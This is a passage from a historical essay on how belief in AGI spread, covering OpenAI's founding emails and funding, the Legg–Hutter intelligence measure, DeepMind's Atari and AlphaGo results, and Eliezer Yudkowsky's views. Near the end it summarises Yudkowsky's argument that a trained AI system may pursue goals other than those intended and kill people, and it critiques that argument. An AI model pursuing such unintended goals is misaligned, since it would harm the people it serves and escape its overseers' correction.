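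At the trial, Musk gave himself more of the credit. "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people," he testified, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He may well have thought of the name, since the founders were still looking for one in late November. His claim to the idea is less consistent with the emails, in which Altman makes the proposals and Musk agrees to them. OpenAI (2025) adds in its counterclaims against Musk that Altman had already discussed the lab with Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. (OpenAI's lawyers date the phrase "the first general AI" to May, but it comes from the June email.) Musk had tried to buy DeepMind before Google bought it, so he may have talked about a rival lab before Altman wrote to him.

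### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk testified that OpenAI would not exist if Google's Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist". The word is modelled on "racist" and means someone who unfairly favours their own species, in this case over intelligent machines. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls this an "oft-told story", and Fortune (2026) reports that he attributed the company's entire history to the insult.

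The New York Times history of the AI race has the fullest account of the argument. Page and Musk argued late at night at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing and called Musk a "specieist". Musk later called the insult "the last straw". According to his biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human.

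Page's accusation makes sense only if machines could have minds and interests of their own, since otherwise Musk would have nobody to be prejudiced against. Even if they could, it would not follow that people should let machines replace them, because a person can think a conscious machine deserves consideration and still object to it killing everyone.

Some of the more than thirty guests at the party gathered to listen, so there were other witnesses to the quarrel, but several of the most striking details come only from Musk. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* reports his testimony that when he raised the possibility of AI wiping out humanity, Page said this would be "fine" as long as AI survived. Musk also says that Page refused ever to speak to him again after he recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google. Courthouse News also reports Musk's testimony that the insult made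 him concerned about Google's lead in AI. Only Musk can know whether it did, and by 2026 he had an interest in showing that he founded OpenAI for the sake of humanity.

Musk's 2024 complaint and Isaacson both date Musk's arguments with Page to 2013. If Page used the word in July 2015, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan, so the insult cannot have been his reason for agreeing. If Page used it in 2013, about two years passed before Altman wrote to Musk, and the emails don't show Musk doing anything about a new lab in that time. The two men may have had the same argument more than once, since Musk says he used to stay at Page's house and talk about AI late into the night. Either way, a long disagreement with Page would explain why Musk was so receptive to an email about beating Google.

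### The July dinner and the meeting at SpaceX

In July 2015, Musk had dinner with Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and several others. Sutskever was then a researcher at Google and a leading expert in deep learning, which trains large layered networks on data and had recently transformed AI. According to OpenAI, the group discussed whether a new AGI project could catch up with DeepMind and stay competitive. Altman and Brockman decided to start the project immediately after the dinner, and spent the summer and autumn recruiting.

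In August, the safety board that Google had promised DeepMind's founders met at SpaceX. Musk had invested in DeepMind and warned loudly about AGI, so he was a natural person to involve. Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, says Musk used what he learned there to found a rival.

Musk cannot have got the idea of a rival from that meeting. Altman had proposed one in May, Musk had agreed to a detailed plan in June, and by July the group was openly comparing itself with DeepMind. Mallaby could still be right in a narrower sense, because Musk may have heard something about DeepMind's progress that made him more determined or helped him decide what the new lab needed. His involvement did grow. In June, Altman had asked him to help with governance and visit perhaps once a month, and in November Musk offered as much of his time as would be useful. OpenAI's lawyers say Musk wanted a bigger part after meeting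 the people Altman and Brockman hoped to hire, though the two explanations could both be true.

The early dates show that Musk did not take the idea from DeepMind's safety board, but also that he attended the board's meeting after agreeing to help start a competitor. If Hassabis and his colleagues did not know about that agreement, they had good reason to feel deceived.

### Control and structure

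By October, Altman was working on funding and governance. According to Field, he suggested that Musk commit $100 million initially and asked about a further $30 million over five years. He hoped to have Gates "locked down" within a week, but doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would contribute, because Facebook had its own AI lab. He also proposed a Safety Board, with only himself and Musk as members at first, to act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

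On 20 November, Altman described the project as "YC AI", a Delaware non-profit. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on its board and later elect two outsiders. Its bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk objected that the lab looked like a subsidiary of Y Combinator. He also thought that paying people partly in Y Combinator shares confused their incentives, and that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would "probably" be better.

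Apparently a few days later, after a phone call with Brockman, Musk proposed an independent charity instead. Its "crystal clear focus" would be on making the arrival of strong AI go well and on spreading the technology widely. It would still try to earn more than it spent, but would keep any surplus in reserve. Musk said in court that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit company and "specifically chose not to". The emails only partly support this, since his first suggestion in November included an ordinary company.

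In this exchange, Musk also offered the lab Tesla's sensor data, said that employees could take SpaceX shares if they preferred them, and accepted that he would have to admit publicly how involved he was. If AI really was potentially the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". He suggested naming the lab "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman suggested "Axon", or something to do with the computer scientist Alan Turing. Musk liked the Turing idea but wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because it would sound too much like replacing humans.

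### The launch and DeepMind's counteroffers

The founders incorporated OpenAI on 8 December 2015 and spent the same day arguing about the opening paragraphs of its announcement. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people and that he was not sure Brockman understood this. Musk's and Altman's drafts both included the warning that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version had "the work is difficult" instead.

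The founders probably had good reason to drop the line about pay. On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone in the group the next day to try to kill the project. Most of the field was in Montreal that week for its biggest conference, NIPS, and DeepMind's people were "literally cornering" OpenAI's recruits there. Altman wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year before the offers arrived. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". At 12:15, with the announcement due at 1:30, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

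Brockman recorded what happened next in an email to Musk in February 2016. The founding team had started with offers of $175,000 each. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000, or 57%, and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. The raise was a response to the threat from DeepMind, which Musk had heard about only secondhand, through Altman. DeepMind may not have been the highest bidder. Brockman listed an offer of $250,000 a year from DeepMind to one team member, apparently John Schulman, which was less than OpenAI's new salary of $275,000. Another, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's lab.

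In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) named Sutskever as research director, Brockman as chief technology officer, and Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Seven other engineers and scientists completed the founding team. The lab said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

The founders did not announce that this openness had a limit. In January 2016, a correspondent sent Musk a blog post that criticised the policy, and Sutskever summarised its argument for the others. According to the post, if AI improves very suddenly once it works, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe one. Sutskever did not dispute this. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that "Open" meant everyone should benefit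 from AI after somebody had built it. He added that sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup".

### The billion dollars

OpenAI announced that its funders had committed $1 billion. Altman and Brockman had at first planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google's and Facebook's spending. He suggested a $1 billion commitment and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

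The founders were careful to write that the funders had "committed" the money and that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Reporters were less precise. Fortune (2015) referred that day to "the $1 billion donated", and the next day MIT Technology Review ran a story titled *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

OpenAI's non-profit received about 13% of the money pledged to it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) reports, based on tax filings, that the non-profit received $133.2 million in donations from its founding to the end of 2021, most of it before OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. OpenAI (2024) gives a similar total, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

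Musk's own figure for his donations to OpenAI has fallen. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had given about $100 million, and two months later he told CNBC it was something like $50 million. TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to him with confidence, and it calculated a maximum of $57.4 million by subtracting everyone else's known gifts from the total. *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026) reports that he settled on $38 million at the trial. He admitted this in answer to a direct question, and it fits OpenAI's figure, so it is probably about right.

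Musk promised to cover whatever the others did not, which would have cost him more than $850 million. He says he gave less because he lost faith in the mission, and that he also contributed his reputation, which had its own value. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he called the other side's questions about this "unfair" and "misleading". According to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, he stopped his regular payments that year, while the founders were fighting over who would control the company. Altman testified that this left OpenAI with very little cash. In 2018 OpenAI raised just under $50 million, half of its target.

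Many of the donors who made up the difference were not named in the announcement. The largest clearly identified gift after Musk's came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gives away much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, which was not on the launch list. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out a grant of $30 million over three years. Another $30 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from donors who can remain anonymous. Altman lent the lab $3.75 million to get started and then forgave the debt. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who was on the list, gave about $6 million through his foundation. YC Research, a non-profit linked to Y Combinator, was also on the list but gave nothing. Gifts in kind included a $129,000 computer from Nvidia and almost $250,000 worth of Teslas, which OpenAI gave to employees as part of their pay.

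The announcement lists Peter Thiel among the people "donating to support OpenAI". OpenAI did not publish individual pledges, so the size of his is unknown. TechCrunch found no record that he gave anything, and his venture capital firm did not answer its questions. He could have given anonymously. OpenAI received a $100,000 gift in 2018 through Donors Trust, a fund popular with conservatives and libertarians, but nothing connects that gift to Thiel in particular. Writers who list him among OpenAI's early funders are probably relying on the announcement, which is evidence only that he let the founders use his name. He played a much larger part in founding DeepMind.

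### When AGI became the official mission

In the announcement, Brockman and Sutskever wrote about "human-level AI" and did not use the terms "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence". They expected AI systems eventually to reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task", and said it was hard to imagine how much good or harm this might do. An attentive reader would have understood that OpenAI was interested in AGI, but Brockman and Sutskever did not mention that its founders intended to build the first one or that they wanted to beat Google to it.

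Brockman's emails suggest a reason for leaving this out. He told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to "enter the field as a neutral group" and collaborate widely, and he thought its message should appeal above all to researchers. A promise to win a race to AGI would have put off many of them, some because they worked at Google and others because they still thought the goal was silly. DeepMind's founders had also left AGI out of their motto while discussing it freely with investors.

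OpenAI's descriptions of its goal changed as follows:

| Date | Where it appeared | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman's email to Musk | "create the first general AI" |
| December 2015 | Launch announcement | "advance digital intelligence" |
| About 2017 | OpenAI's website | "build safe AGI" |
| April 2018 | Charter | ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |
| November 2025 | Tax return for 2024 | ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

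The wording of the announcement has changed slightly since the launch. MIT Technology Review quoted it the next day as calling for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible". Without "safely", the sentence is a stronger promise to distribute AI, and it omits the reservation about safety that Sutskever explained to Musk three weeks after the launch.

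Sources disagree about the purpose stated in OpenAI's 2015 founding certificate. Field's summary of the trial exhibits gives it as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", while OpenAI's counterclaims give it as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". OpenAI's version is more likely to be the original, because its lawyers were arguing that the company had pursued AGI for everyone's benefit since its founding, and a certificate that mentioned AGI would have been their best evidence. Field was probably looking at a later revision.

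The term "AGI" seems to have become part of OpenAI's official mission in about 2017. On an undated page of its website, from when it had sixty staff, OpenAI gave its mission as "to build safe AGI" and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. Open Philanthropy kept a copy with the papers for its March 2017 grant, which suggests the page dates from around then, about a year before the Charter.

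The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) nevertheless treated the Charter as a change of direction when it came out in April 2018, and described OpenAI as now "all-in on AGI". The Charter added a definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The launch announcement had referred to intellectual tasks and required a machine only to match people. Under the Charter, a machine has to do better than people, but only at most of the work that somebody would pay for. Taken literally, the definition also covers a good deal of physical labour, so a brilliant system that could not fix a pipe or care for a patient might fall short. A year later, in *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever replaced "highly autonomous" with "automated", which sounds like a lower standard, though they did not comment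 on the change.

The Charter also departs from the June 2015 plan, in which Altman wanted to create the first AGI. OpenAI now said it would try to build AGI itself but would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to do so safely. It still insisted that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, so in practice it would be competing to build AGI first.

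The aim of "individual empowerment" changed as well. In the announcement, OpenAI still said it believed AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". The mission in the Charter requires only that AGI benefit everyone. A single owner could in principle achieve that by building AGI, keeping control of it and sharing the proceeds. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that unduly concentrate power, but in 2015 Altman had treated spreading the technology itself as the main safeguard.

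OpenAI took much longer to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in its tax returns. American charities have to describe their mission to the tax authorities every year, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's answers from 2016 to 2024. The first repeated the launch announcement's sentence about digital intelligence and added that OpenAI wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". OpenAI dropped that promise in 2018. In 2021 it changed "digital intelligence" to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The full phrase first appears in OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025), which names Altman as the signing officer and is dated 17 November 2025, nearly ten years after the launch. By then OpenAI had removed the rest of the statement, including every mention of safety.

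## The view that research results carried the idea

Legg, Hassabis and Sutskever would probably all say that the idea of AGI spread as scientific ideas ordinarily do, through research results. On this view, whether a machine could have general intelligence was always a scientific question, but most researchers ignored it because there were no results to persuade them. Opinion changed when machines began to learn skills that nobody had programmed into them, and the founders had understood the evidence earlier than other people.

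Legg's account of the field gives this view some support. In the comments on his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". If so, some scientists already took AGI seriously, and good results would have made it safer for them to say so.

### Turning the goal into a number

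It is easier to treat a question as scientific when somebody can say what would count as progress. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave a formula for the definition they had worked out in Lugano:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and a numerical reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, up to 1. Σ adds up the results for every environment a computer could simulate. K, the environment's complexity, is again the length in bits of its shortest program. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has a very high K because no short program will produce it.

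Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit of K. They did this because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what they have seen. Someone asked in an intelligence test what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, but its next number is 58. An intelligent agent has to assume the simpler pattern, so Legg and Hutter wanted a measure under which that assumption is usually right.

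Suppose there were only two environments, one with a K of 1 and the other with a K of 3. Their weights would be 1/2 and 1/8. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second scores 0.45 + 0.0125, or 0.4625. An agent that earns 0.6 in both scores 0.3 + 0.075, or 0.375.

This is an odd result for a measure of general intelligence, because the second agent is competent in every environment and earns more reward in total, yet scores lower than an agent that is nearly useless in half of them. The second agent would score only 0.425 even if it earned a perfect 1 in the more complex environment. With infinitely many environments, a specialist has less of an advantage, because it does well in only a few of them. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, for example, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward. They also wonder whether people would score much higher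 than some existing learning programs, since much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

Nobody can compute K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one for some output would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those would still be running, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. A researcher can therefore find a short program but can't always prove that it is the shortest.

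The length of a program also depends on the language. Legg and Hutter pointed out that changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a few bits can change the ranking. If another language gave the first environment in the example a K of 3 and the second a K of 1, the uneven agent's score would fall to 0.1625 and the even agent's would stay at 0.375. They admitted that they had no elegant solution to this problem.

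In September 2011, when DeepMind was ten months old, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the definition into a test that a computer could run. Legg and Veness generated random programs in a very simple programming language and used each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often by chance, so the test gives simple environments more weight without anyone having to calculate K. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, which removed the ones that would never stop. They expected the choice of language to affect the scores, but hoped the effect would not be large enough to make the test useless.

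Legg later moved away from the formula. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a podcast interview from October 2023, he called the choice of language "an unresolved part of the whole problem". By then he preferred to start from human intelligence, which people know to be possible and powerful, and to test machines on a wide range of things people can do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection has some merit, since the problems people care about may not be the ones with the shortest programs.

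The formula for universal intelligence probably converted few sceptics, and the results that did change opinion were measured in game scores rather than universal intelligence. The formula was more useful as a description of what to build, which was a single learner that could earn rewards in many environments. DeepMind's first famous system was a small version of such a learner.

### Legg's forecast

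Legg's argument that AGI was fairly near started from computing power. In the 2009 post, he plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and predicted about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that hardware was unlikely to remain the obstacle and that the "main question is whether we can find the right algorithms."

For ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he worked out his probabilities more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely single year, but the mean was 2028 because he gave a fair amount of probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

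Carl Shulman, one of the commenters, thought this range needed a good explanation, since other people with similar knowledge disagreed. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He said the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends mostly shared his estimate, but admitted they were probably a biased sample. Shulman had the stronger argument, because Legg's narrow range depended on both fast enough machines and the right algorithm. A trend in computing power can help predict when machines will be fast enough, but it is little help in predicting when somebody will find the algorithm.

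Legg has kept the central date ever since. At the end of 2011 he left the mode and mean of his forecast unchanged, although earlier that year he had told Alexander Kruel that he was 90% confident of AGI only by 2050. In 2023 he told Patel that the chance of AGI by 2028 was 50%. By then he put more emphasis on data. Kurzweil's book had convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially, which would make it increasingly valuable to find algorithms that could use them. He had expected that in the 2020s people would be able to train a machine on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he thought this had now happened. He said he would not be surprised if AGI took longer.

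Legg gave his next estimate in a Google DeepMind podcast episode, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (11 December 2025), which The Decoder covered in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later.

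"Minimal AGI" is close to what Legg had simply called AGI when he spoke to Patel, so mostly the name had changed. Still, a reader of the 2009 post might have expected "roughly human level AGI" in 2028 to mean more than this. Legg had once thought 2025 the most likely year, but by his own account it was ending without even minimal AGI. His forecast covered too wide a range of dates for this to refute it, and it was far closer to later expert opinion than most people in 2009 would have guessed. The forecast also shows that Legg believed in AGI well before any machine had convincingly demonstrated it.

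### What DeepMind took from the brain

Hassabis and Legg thought neuroscience could shorten the search for algorithms. In his 2010 talk at the Singularity Summit, Hassabis proposed borrowing the brain's general methods without copying its wiring. Legg reasoned that this might work because the brain is a general intelligence that already exists, so anything researchers learn about how it works narrows the designs worth trying.

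Legg's main example was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. People had often told him that it had nothing to do with AGI. He answered that the brain does something very similar, continually revising its predictions of reward. He doubted that neuroscientists would understand the cortex, the brain's outer layer, soon enough to help, but guessed that artificial neural networks and related methods would do its job within ten years. DeepMind's Atari program used a neural network to interpret the screen and reinforcement learning to choose the moves.

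### Atari

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The program received the picture on the screen, the changes in the score and a list of possible joystick actions. Nobody told it the rules or which shapes were enemies.

The program used the last four frames it had seen, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to grey. For each possible action, a neural network estimated the total future reward, counting distant rewards for less. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes took a random one to discover new possibilities. It then compared its estimate with the reward it had just received plus its best estimate for what would come next, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. Over many games, this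 raised the estimates for earlier moves that led to a reward. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the program's predicted reward rose when an enemy appeared and peaked just before its torpedo hit the enemy.

Consecutive frames look almost the same, which makes them poor training material. The team therefore stored the last million frames and trained the network on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. When DeepMind published a larger version in *Nature*, Kumaran and Hassabis called this mechanism "neurobiologically inspired" in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015). They compared it to the way the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, replays recent experiences during rest, and added that the program did much worse without experience replay.

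The replay mechanism is the best evidence that Hassabis's approach worked, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mnih and colleagues credited experience replay to a 1993 report on robot learning and justified it on statistical grounds. Neuroscience may have made DeepMind more confident in the technique, but computer scientists had known about it for twenty years.

The 2013 program beat every earlier method on six of the seven games. Its average scores were as follows, next to those of a human expert who had practised each game for about two hours:

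| Game | Random play | DeepMind's program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| *Enduro* | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| *Pong* | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| *Beam Rider* | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| *Q\*bert* | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| *Seaquest* | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| *Space Invaders* | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

The program beat the expert on three games. Mnih and colleagues called its result on *Beam Rider* "close to human performance", which was generous because the program scored 55% as much as the expert. It did badly on the other three games, which the researchers thought required planning over longer periods.

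The learning method was general enough that the team used the same network design and almost the same settings for every game. The exception was *Space Invaders*. The program normally processed only every fourth frame, which made the game's blinking lasers invisible, so the team changed the setting to every third frame. The trained programs were much less general, because the network learned each game separately and one trained on *Breakout* could not play *Pong*.

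Legg's 2011 milestone for AGI combined two abilities, learning many games and carrying knowledge from one game to another. The Atari work made a good start on the first and did not attempt the second. The 2015 version played 49 games and beat earlier methods on 43 of them. In more than half of the 49, it reached over 75% of the level of a professional games tester. In *Breakout* it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a reinforcement learning textbook, a few Atari games remained difficult, and in 2020 a system with an extra controller to manage its learning in different games succeeded across 57 games.

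Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale of DeepMind, so the talks began before the first Atari paper came out that December. News of Google's purchase followed a month later. Google's executives may have seen the work before it was published, and it would have helped to justify the price. But they based their opening offer on a price per researcher, which suggests that they mainly wanted the people.

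Attitudes among researchers changed more slowly. Legg told Patel that when DeepMind hired its first AGI safety researcher, in about 2013, the man would only do the work part-time. He had already published on the subject, but he worried that giving up his other research would hurt his career.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in a five-game match in Seoul. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to examine them all, so AlphaGo searched ahead through the most promising lines of play. One neural network, trained at first on human games, suggested plausible moves, and another estimated who was winning. AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself.

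The most famous moment was the 37th move of the second game, which surprised expert commentators. Legg told Patel that AlphaGo had rated the move as unlikely but plausible, and that its search then showed how good the move was. He considers this real creativity because the program could not have copied the move from people.

AlphaGo could play only Go, so it would have scored poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure, as Deep Blue would have. But its method could be used for more than Go. Hodson writes that DeepMind used a similar design for a program that learned chess from scratch and became the strongest player in history after nine hours of playing against itself. That was a large step beyond Deep Blue, though people still had to choose the game and supply its rules.

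About 280 million people watched the match in Seoul, and by Hodson's account DeepMind's win came ten years earlier than experts had predicted. The win also strengthened Hassabis's position inside Google and made it easier for the company to keep funding DeepMind, which lost £282 million in 2017 and spent £200 million on staff alone that year. Hodson describes favourable publicity as one of DeepMind's sources of leverage over its owner. DeepMind could also keep hiring, and by 2019 Hassabis's programme had attracted hundreds of researchers.

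Legg credits AlphaGo with changing "some people's minds", which seems about right. Yudkowsky had expected breakthroughs to have little effect on outsiders. *Will AGI surprise the world?* quotes his forecast that the rest of society "can't see any difference" between the latest result and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. A computer beating a champion at a board game must have looked familiar to many viewers. Yudkowsky was probably right about the public for several years after the match, since Legg said in 2023 that AGI had been "a fringe term not that long ago". Specialists had more reason to be impressed, because they knew how hard Go was and that AlphaGo had learned most of its skill.

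### Whether the results came too late

DeepMind's first investors committed their money about three years before the Atari paper, so the paper's results cannot explain the company's founding. The case of OpenAI is less clear, because it started after the Atari results but three months before AlphaGo's match. At their dinner in July 2015, OpenAI's founders discussed whether they could catch up with DeepMind, so they evidently thought DeepMind had achieved something. But Altman had told Musk that the reason to start a lab was so that someone other than Google would build AI first.

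The result that probably did most to bring in money came from outside DeepMind. In 2012, Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton trained a deep network that did far better than earlier systems at recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Legg told Patel that ImageNet was "very influential in attracting investment to the field". Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind also used some of the 2012 team's code in the Atari program.

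Yet the image system was narrow, since it could only sort pictures into categories. An investor could reasonably have concluded from it that narrow AI was about to become very profitable. The people who presented such results as steps towards AGI already believed in it. On Google's research blog, Kumaran and Hassabis called the Atari program the first "general purpose learning agent" of its kind to be demonstrated, and imagined asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. A more cautious writer could have described the same experiment as an advance in software that plays video games.

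Money also produced results. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, discusses an estimate by OpenAI that the largest AI experiment used 300,000 times as much computation as the largest one six years earlier, doubling every three and a half months. The supercomputers in Legg's forecast doubled in speed only about every year and a half, so most of this growth must have come from organisations running much bigger experiments rather than from faster machines. The largest experiment was AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. Few university departments could have paid for it, but Google could, and it had bought DeepMind before AlphaGo existed.

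Defenders of the view can answer that scientists usually need money before they have results, so early funding does not show that evidence was unimportant. The founders also had evidence in 2010. Computing power was growing predictably, neuroscientists were learning how the brain uses rewards, and, as Legg reminded Patel, deep learning had been getting started since about 2008. This evidence is a good explanation of why Legg believed in AGI, but a weaker one for the investors, most of whom could not judge the neuroscience.

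The defenders have a better argument in the case of Webmind, which also had clever founders who wanted to build general intelligence and investors excited by the idea, but produced no striking results and closed when the boom ended. DeepMind had its Atari results and AlphaGo, and OpenAI eventually had the language models behind ChatGPT. Google's wealth also helped DeepMind survive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of research results. But it is hard to believe that large companies would have kept paying for AGI into the 2020s if the research had gone as badly as Webmind's.

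Legg himself told Patel that DeepMind had perhaps sped up research a bit, but that good ideas are often "in the air" and many of the same advances would have happened before long anyway. If he is right, somebody else would have built a program that learned Atari games, though they might not have publicly connected it to AGI.

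## The view that people warning about AGI spread it

On 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reprints the full post, in which Altman said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

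By then Yudkowsky was best known for predicting that AGI would kill everyone. If Altman was right, the idea spread partly because people warned against it. Some critics of the industry agree. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. One of its examples is Geoffrey Hinton, but he fits the claim badly because he spent decades building neural networks and began to warn about them only in 2023.

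Altman was not a neutral judge. Yudkowsky dreads AGI, so saying that he hastened it was likely to annoy him, and Smoking Robot took the post as Altman hitting back at a critic. Altman also had no part in DeepMind's funding in 2010. But he knows why he started OpenAI, and his claims are specific enough to check. In December 2022 Yudkowsky said that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence must have come through Yudkowsky's writing or through other people.

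### From hastening AGI to fearing it

Yudkowsky was twenty when he co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and he wanted to bring about the singularity as soon as possible. He assumed that a machine much more intelligent than people would also understand better than people what was right, and would act on it. Within a few years he decided he was wrong. Intelligence helps a machine achieve whatever goal it has but does not determine what that goal is, so a very intelligent machine could pursue something worthless. The institute turned to the problem of building "friendly" AI, whose goals would be good for people, but its staff still assumed that somebody ought to build it.

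In the *Full Transcript* of his 2023 interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky uses an analogy to explain why this is hard. Over millions of generations, natural selection shaped people by a single standard, how many copies of their genes they left. People came to want things that usually led to survival and children, such as sex and rich food, rather than copies of their genes, which for most of history they did not know existed. Once they could make condoms and ice cream, they could satisfy those desires without leaving more descendants.

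Engineers train an AI system in a roughly similar way, by repeatedly adjusting it until its behaviour scores well on some measure. Yudkowsky concludes that the system may end up wanting something other than what they trained it for. It could kill people without hating them, because "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". The analogy shows only that this could happen. Unlike evolution, engineers can plan, and they can test a system and change it. Yudkowsky answers that they will not get a second try with the first system powerful enough to kill everyone.

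Yudkowsky met Peter Thiel in 2005. Thiel began to fund the Singularity Institute that year, and the Singularity Summit followed in 2006, according to a passage from Keach Hagey's biography of Altman in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*. Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, so the institute's staff had tried to look more credible by making Ben Goertzel director of research, but they found that this changed very little. Having a famous investor as a donor impressed people more and gave the institute some standing.

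Goertzel was trying to persuade Thiel in the same period. According to MIT Technology Review, he spent a day promoting AGI to Thiel at the Four Seasons hotel in San Francisco, sometime between the closure of Webmind and the publication of Goertzel's book. Goertzel wanted AGI soon and Yudkowsky expected it to be a catastrophe, but both were telling Thiel that people could build it and that it would change everything. An investor could accept those two claims without deciding who was right about the outcome.

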